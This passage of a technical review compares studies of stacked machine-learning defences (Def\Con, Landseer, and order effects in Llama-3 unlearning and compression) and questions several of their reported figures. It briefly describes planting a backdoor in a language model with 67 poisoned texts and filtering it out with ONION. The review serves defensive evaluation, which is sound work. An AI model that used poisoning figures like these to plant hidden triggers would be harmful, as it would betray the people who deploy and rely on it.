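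Pruning an adversarially trained model was another. Robust accuracy fell from 77% to 46% on Fashion-MNIST and from 37% to zero on UTKFace, and tuning did not help. Duddu and colleagues suggest that the weights that store backdoors overlap with those that make the model robust to adversarial examples. But their UTKFace figures are odd, because the model with both defences was 80% accurate, the same as an unprotected model, whereas adversarial training alone gave 73% and pruning alone 65%. The adversarial training may have been lost in some other way, or never applied.

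Def\Con predicts no conflict for this pair because the defences act at different stages and adversarial training doesn't rely on a weakness. Applying question 2 to every pair, regardless of stage, would detect this conflict, but it would also wrongly predict conflicts for four pairs that worked. The untuned balanced accuracy would fall from 81% to 78%.

The third missed conflict was between a data watermark and DAWN. On UTKFace, a copy of the model reproduced 62% of DAWN's planted answers, compared with 78% when DAWN was used alone. There were only about 21 planted answers, so the difference is about three answers. Tuning raised the figure to 70%, which Duddu and colleagues accept as similar to 78%.

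The tuned version provides much stronger evidence than the percentages suggest, because it planted ten times as many answers. Random guessing between the two classes would match at least 62% of 21 answers about one time in five, but at least 70% of 213 answers only a few times in a billion. However, the tuned version also makes the service give a wrong answer to one query in 50 instead of one in 500.

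Tuning could also have lowered Def\Con's accuracy by resolving conflicts it had correctly predicted. Tuning resolved the conflict for one pair, a data watermark followed by pruning, but only on Fashion-MNIST. The conflict remained on UTKFace, so the verdict did not change.

### Pairs and costs left out of the tests

Duddu and colleagues left untested ten pairs in which both defences act during training, including every pairing of DP-SGD, adversarial training and fairness training. Def\Con predicts a conflict for all ten. Testing them would have meant redesigning the defences or applying them one after another, which the paper leaves to future work. One more pair, DP-SGD followed by pruning, appears in neither set of results, apparently because of a counting error.

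No experiment therefore tested whether a second change to the whole model undoes the first when both happen at the same stage. The language-model experiments by Meng and colleagues offer some evidence, because their defences all change the weights by further training or direct editing. Def\Con would probably predict a conflict in all 144 combinations. The second defence worked but weakened the first in only 57 of them, even counting tiny losses, so treating every such pair as a conflict looks far too pessimistic.

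The paper also states this rule inconsistently. In the main text, it is enough for a conflict that the second defence changes the whole model or dataset, but the formal version in the appendix requires the first defence to have done so too. Suppose a vendor marks some images and a company then replaces the entire dataset with synthetic images. Def\Con predicts a conflict under the main text's rule but not under the appendix's, although replacing the images could destroy the mark.

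Def\Con does not account for losses in ordinary accuracy. Duddu and colleagues report that every pair it correctly approved kept acceptable accuracy, but they compare each pair with the less accurate of its two defences. On UTKFace, a two-class task, an unprotected model reached 80% accuracy, and pruning alone lowered this to 65%. Fairness training followed by pruning reached 67%, so its accuracy counted as acceptable.

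The standard for protection is relative too. On Fashion-MNIST, pruning alone left a backdoor working 66% of the time, so a pair that includes pruning could count as effective with almost no protection against backdoors. At least one measurement looks wrong. Fairness training alone left a gap of 11 percentage points in error rates between the sexes, but adding a backdoor watermark supposedly reduced it to exactly zero in all five runs. Exact equality is very unlikely on 10,667 test images unless the model gives everyone the same answer.

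Both datasets consist of small images. Duddu and colleagues also tested census records, but only four of the eleven defences could be used on them, and these gave two valid pairs. Explanations worked with adversarial training and with fairness training, as predicted, but neither pair was a demanding test.

### Trials with three defences

Sharma and colleagues point out that Def\Con was designed mainly for pairs. Duddu and colleagues extend it to larger sets by checking two defences at a time and predicting a conflict if any pair fails. Five defences require at most ten comparisons if their order is fixed. The method assumes that defences that work in pairs also work together, so it can't predict a conflict that appears only when a third is added. When several defences share a stage, the procedure in the main text compares only neighbours in the sequence, so if a developer applies A, B and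 C in that order, it doesn't check whether C undoes A.

Duddu and colleagues describe five trials that each combined three defences, but their results table lists six. They started from pairs that had already worked and tested only combinations that Def\Con approved, so the trials could not show whether Def\Con rejects too many. They present the trials as illustrations and report that every combination was effective.

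| Three defences, in order | Result on UTKFace |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, explanations, DAWN | 39% robust accuracy; copy reproduced 73% of planted answers |
| Fine-tuning against backdoors, explanations, DAWN | backdoor still worked 67% of the time; copy reproduced 77% |
| Pruning, explanations, DAWN | backdoor worked 2% of the time; copy reproduced 82% |
| Data watermark, fairness training, explanations | owner detected the watermark every time; no measured fairness gap |
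| Data watermark, fairness training, DAWN | owner detected the watermark every time; copy reproduced 73% |
| Fairness training, pruning, explanations | fairness gap of 8 points; backdoor almost never worked |

The results on Fashion-MNIST are less reassuring, because the error in the explanations was 0.96 with adversarial training, explanations and DAWN combined, compared with 0.12 for explanations alone. That counts as a conflict by the standard used for pairs. The figures for the pruning and fine-tuning trials are identical, including all the standard deviations, so one set is probably a copying error.

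Every trial included explanations, DAWN or both, so none combined three defences that change the owner's model.

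## Stacks of three or more defences and the order they are applied in

A stack is a series of defences that a developer applies to one model in a particular order. Few researchers have tested stacks of three or more, largely because there are so many of them. Three defences, A, B and C, already give 15: each one alone, six ordered pairs (A then B is a different stack from B then A) and six ordered triples. Counting the undefended model as well, n defences give this many stacks:

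Σ (from k = 0 to n) of n! / (n − k)!

| Defences | Sets, ignoring order | Stacks, counting order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 326 |
| 8 | 256 | 109,601 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 108,505,112 |

Testing five defences in every combination and order, with ten one-hour training runs per stack, would take one machine about four and a half months. Trying three settings for each defence would multiply the number of runs for each five-defence stack by 243.

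Many orderings of defences are impossible. Outlier removal works on the dataset, so it has to come before training, while an explanation tool needs a finished model. Only defences at the same stage can swap places, which makes the number of stacks manageable.

### How Landseer builds and compares stacks

Landseer, the framework by Sharma and colleagues, automates these tests. It first turns each published defence into a module with standard inputs and outputs. Modules that act before training take in a dataset and output a dataset. Those that act during training output a trained model, those that act after training output a modified model, and those that act at deployment work on the model's inputs or answers. Some defences need an adapter. For example, one outlier detector outputs only a list of zeros and ones, so Landseer adds a step that deletes the flagged images and passes on the rest.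 Each module goes into a container that includes the exact software versions its code needs.

Landseer then generates every valid stack. The eleven defences in the experiments appear to be two applied before training, five during it, two after it and two at deployment. Each training module starts from a dataset and trains its own model, so a stack can hold only one of them. There are then five options before training (neither defence, either one, or both in either order), six during training (one of the five defences or ordinary training), and five each after training and at deployment. The product is 750, consistent with the "more than 700" combinations that Sharma and colleagues report.

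This design leaves out stacks with two training-stage defences, such as DP-SGD with adversarial training. Def\Con's experiments, which tested pairs, had the same gap.

Many stacks begin with the same steps, so Landseer saves intermediate results and reuses them. By the same count, 750 stacks need only 5 × 6 = 30 full training runs. But 25 stacks share each trained model, so one unrepresentative run could distort the results for all of them. Landseer can repeat runs with different random seeds, but Sharma and colleagues don't report how many runs they did or how much the results varied between them.

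To find the cause of a loss, Landseer builds a graph for each defence, starting with that defence alone. Some links add one more defence to a stack, and others join stacks that contain the same defences in a different order. Landseer also compares every stack's scores with those of the same stack minus the defence under study. It treats a change below 2% as negligible, one between 2% and 5% as moderate and a larger one as severe.

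The search starts with the largest stacks and works down to the smallest one in which the change appears. The invented figures below show how the search would work for a watermark.

| Other defences in the stack | Robust accuracy without the watermark | Robust accuracy with the watermark | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 70% | 69% | −1 |
| Outlier removal, adversarial training | 71% | 70% | −1 |
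| Adversarial training, pruning | 66% | 60% | −6 |
| Outlier removal, adversarial training, pruning | 67% | 61% | −6 |

The full stack shows a severe loss, which persists without outlier removal, so the search narrows to the watermark, adversarial training and pruning. If the watermark does no harm with adversarial training alone or with pruning alone, the search stops and reports the three defences together as the cause.

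Landseer sorts the causes into three types:

- **Pairwise interference:** two defences perform differently together than they do separately.
- **Ordering interference:** the change appears only when the defences come in a particular order.
- **Global interference:** a defence changes the scores of others whenever it is in the stack.

The search can miss problems that get worse in larger stacks. If a watermark lowers robust accuracy by 3 points when combined with adversarial training, and by 20 points when pruning follows, the search reports only the pair. The published algorithm also seems to check only whether any score changed, so a small loss of accuracy in a pair could hide a loss of privacy that begins with the third defence.

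### Getting published defences to run

Sharma and colleagues surveyed 35 defences but left most of them out of their experiments. Eleven had no public code, four worked only on tabular data, such as census records, and six had bugs that the researchers could not fix. They replicated the other 14, or 40%, and used 11 of those. These counts are approximate, because their list of techniques has 37 entries, 12 of them without public code. For comparison, they cite a 2023 study in which Olszewski and colleagues could replicate only about 20% of machine learning papers from leading security conferences.

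Some defences were hard to combine with others even when their code worked. One method for detecting outliers ran on its original data but not on CIFAR-10. Other methods are hard to combine because they span several stages. For example, one form of robust pretraining works only with its own fine-tuning procedure.

The missing defences also limit how well Landseer can check earlier findings. Szyller and Asokan had used radioactive data and the adversarial training method of Madry and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues could not repair the code for radioactive data, and the adversarial training code was incompatible with the rest of the framework. The trigger-set watermark of Adi and colleagues needed outdated software. Landseer's retests therefore use substitutes, so any result that differs from an earlier one may be due to the change of method. Its results still agreed with at least one earlier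 study on 13 of 15 pairs.

### Defences before and during training

Four defences interfered with others in more than 95% of their combinations. Outlier removal and a patch watermark act before training, while adversarial training and DP-SGD act during it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that defences applied at later stages may be easier to combine.

The 95% figure is less alarming than it sounds because it counts improvements as interference and includes ordinary accuracy among the scores. DP-SGD usually lowers accuracy even on its own, so it would count as interfering in almost any stack. Chance also raises the figure. If each score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, two identical stacks would differ by more than 2 points on any given score about 16% of the time. With five independent scores, at least one would differ by that much in 57% of comparisons.

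The results for particular stacks are more informative. The table shows a selection of the results Sharma and colleagues published, which give the direction and class of each change but not the scores. The filter is the autoencoder that cleans each input before it reaches the model.

| Stack | Result |
|---|---|
| Outlier removal, then adversarial training | robust accuracy rose by more than 5% |
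| Adversarial training, then filter | robust accuracy rose by more than 5% |
| Outlier removal and watermark | neither defence's score changed |
| Outlier removal, then explanations | explanations got worse |
| Watermark, outlier removal, adversarial training, filter, pruning | robust accuracy fell |
| The same five defences, then a fingerprint | robust accuracy rose by more than 5% |
| The same five defences, then explanations | robust accuracy rose by more than 5% |

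Removing outliers before training helped adversarial training, but pruning the model afterwards conflicted with it. Duddu and colleagues had also found that pruning destroys much of a model's robustness. Both outlier removal and pruning can protect a model against malicious training data, so a developer who needs that protection as well as robustness might prefer outlier removal. Adversarial training may also fit the remaining images better without the outliers.

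Sharma and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the stage at which each defence is applied, but they compare defences that also differ in method. An outlier detector and a pruning algorithm share little besides their purpose. A better test would apply the same method at two stages.

The favourable pairs also depend on data cleaning and input filters, which Duddu and colleagues excluded from their experiments because earlier work had shown that determined attackers can get around them. Landseer runs standard attacks and assumes that combining defences creates no new kinds of attack. An attacker who knows about an input filter could design adversarial examples that survive it, which might remove the gain from adding it.

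The five-defence stack suggests that results for pairs of defences may not hold in larger stacks. Adding the filter to adversarial training raised robust accuracy, but adding it to a stack that also contained a watermark, outlier removal and pruning lowered it. However, the last two rows show gains of more than 5% from tools that don't change the model, so the drop after adding the filter could be noise.

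Sharma and colleagues call these results global interference. That doesn't match their definition, because they report that the filter, the fingerprint and the explanations caused interference only in these arrangements.

### When a third defence makes order matter

With no other defences applied, outlier removal and the watermark worked equally well in either order. When adversarial training or pruning followed, removing outliers first gave a watermark accuracy more than 5% higher than adding the watermark first. Removing outliers first also worked better in a stack of four, with both the filter and pruning after training.

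Sharma and colleagues don't explain this, but their settings suggest a reason. The watermark's patch is on 5,000 training images, a tenth of the total, and the outlier detector's expected share of outliers is also a tenth. If the watermark is applied first, the detector may remove many of the marked images, whereas all of them reach the model if outlier removal comes first.

A model can learn a patch from far fewer than 5,000 images, so losing some of the 5,000 may make no difference until another defence weakens the mark. Similarly, Waheed and colleagues needed only 67 marked texts to plant a backdoor in a language model under ordinary training, but that number was far too small under DP-SGD.

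If this explanation is right, order should matter only when the third defence's effect depends on the number of marked records. Waheed and colleagues also tested ONION, a filter that deletes out-of-place words from training texts and from the model's inputs. With ONION applied, the backdoor worked about 7% to 8% of the time, whether 6 or 3,367 texts carried it. With such a filter in the stack, the watermark would fail in either order.

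When pruning was in the stack, the outlier detector's score also changed by 2% to 5% with the order. This suggests caution, because pruning takes place after training, when the detector has already finished, and shouldn't affect that score. The change in watermark accuracy is more convincing because it was larger and appeared with different later defences, but it may still matter little in practice. A fall from 98% to 92%, for instance, would count as severe but leave the owner with ample evidence.

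### What pairwise tests can miss

Let m be watermark accuracy, O outlier removal, W the watermark and A adversarial training. Landseer's result is then

m(O → W) ≈ m(W → O), but m(O → W → A) > m(W → O → A)

A developer who tests the defences only in pairs sees the two equal scores and concludes that the order doesn't matter. Repeating those tests wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the order changes the result only when all three defences are present.

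If two orders of the same defences both pass Def\Con's pairwise checks, the method gives no basis for choosing between them, even though one may work much better once the later defences are in place. Duddu and colleagues, however, call the pairwise checks "principled and not limiting".

Def\Con predicts that adversarial training damages a backdoor watermark, so it would reject this stack in either order. That result is of limited use to a developer who needs all three protections and wants to know which order does the least harm.

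Pairwise checks can still rule out bad combinations with few tests. A developer could then test the whole stack if it passes. With two defences before training, one during it and two after it, there are only four possible orders. Testing all four, then testing the best one with each defence left out in turn, takes nine tests instead of 326. Comparing the full stack with the five smaller stacks would show whether any defence harms the others, though not always which combination is responsible.

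### One small network with fixed settings

Landseer's experiments used one dataset, CIFAR-10, and one network, ResNet-20, which is very small by current standards. A larger network might have enough capacity to learn a watermark and resist adversarial examples at the same time. It might also memorise more of its training data, which would make privacy harder to protect.

Sharma and colleagues did not tune the defences to work together. They left this to future work because it would greatly enlarge the search. Some of the losses might disappear with a different pruning threshold or more watermarked images.

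Landseer also kept each defence's original optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. If two defences use different optimisers and this lowers a score, Landseer counts the drop as interference. A developer who used one optimiser throughout might not see the same drop.

### Order effects in language models

Kolbeinsson and colleagues measured much larger order effects in Llama-3 8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. Some of their experiments combined compression with unlearning, which removes hazardous knowledge. Developers compress most language models before release, so a stack often includes compression as an extra step.

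Order sensitivity here is the absolute difference between a model's scores when the same two changes are applied in opposite orders. The table gives accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological and computer security knowledge. A lower score means better unlearning, and random guessing scores 25%. SparseGPT and Wanda are pruning methods that here deleted a quarter of the weights, while GPTQ and AWQ stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16.

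| Unlearning method | Compression method | Unlearning first | Compression first | Order sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | SparseGPT | 27% | 50% | 23 points |
| Gradient difference | Wanda | 35% | 52% | 17 points |
| RMU | SparseGPT | 28% | 31% | 3 points |
| RMU | GPTQ | 27% | 45% | 18 points |
| RMU | AWQ | 29% | 27% | 2 points |

When gradient difference unlearning came before SparseGPT pruning, the model's score fell close to random guessing. When pruning came first, the model still answered half the questions correctly. Unlearning first was the safer choice in four of these five cases, but no single rule covers every kind of change. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues edited facts instead of removing knowledge, editing first worked better with GPTQ, while compressing first worked better with AWQ.

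The choice of order can also involve a trade-off between removing hazardous knowledge and keeping general knowledge. When gradient difference was used for unlearning and GPTQ for compression, both orders removed most of the hazardous knowledge. The model scored 24% on the hazardous questions when unlearning came first and 27% when compression came first, but its scores on MMLU, the general knowledge exam, were 32% and 56% respectively. A developer who checked only the hazardous questions would have chosen to unlearn first, which did much more damage to the model's general knowledge.

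Kolbeinsson and colleagues also tried combinations of all three kinds of change, and report that compression continued to make editing and unlearning less effective.
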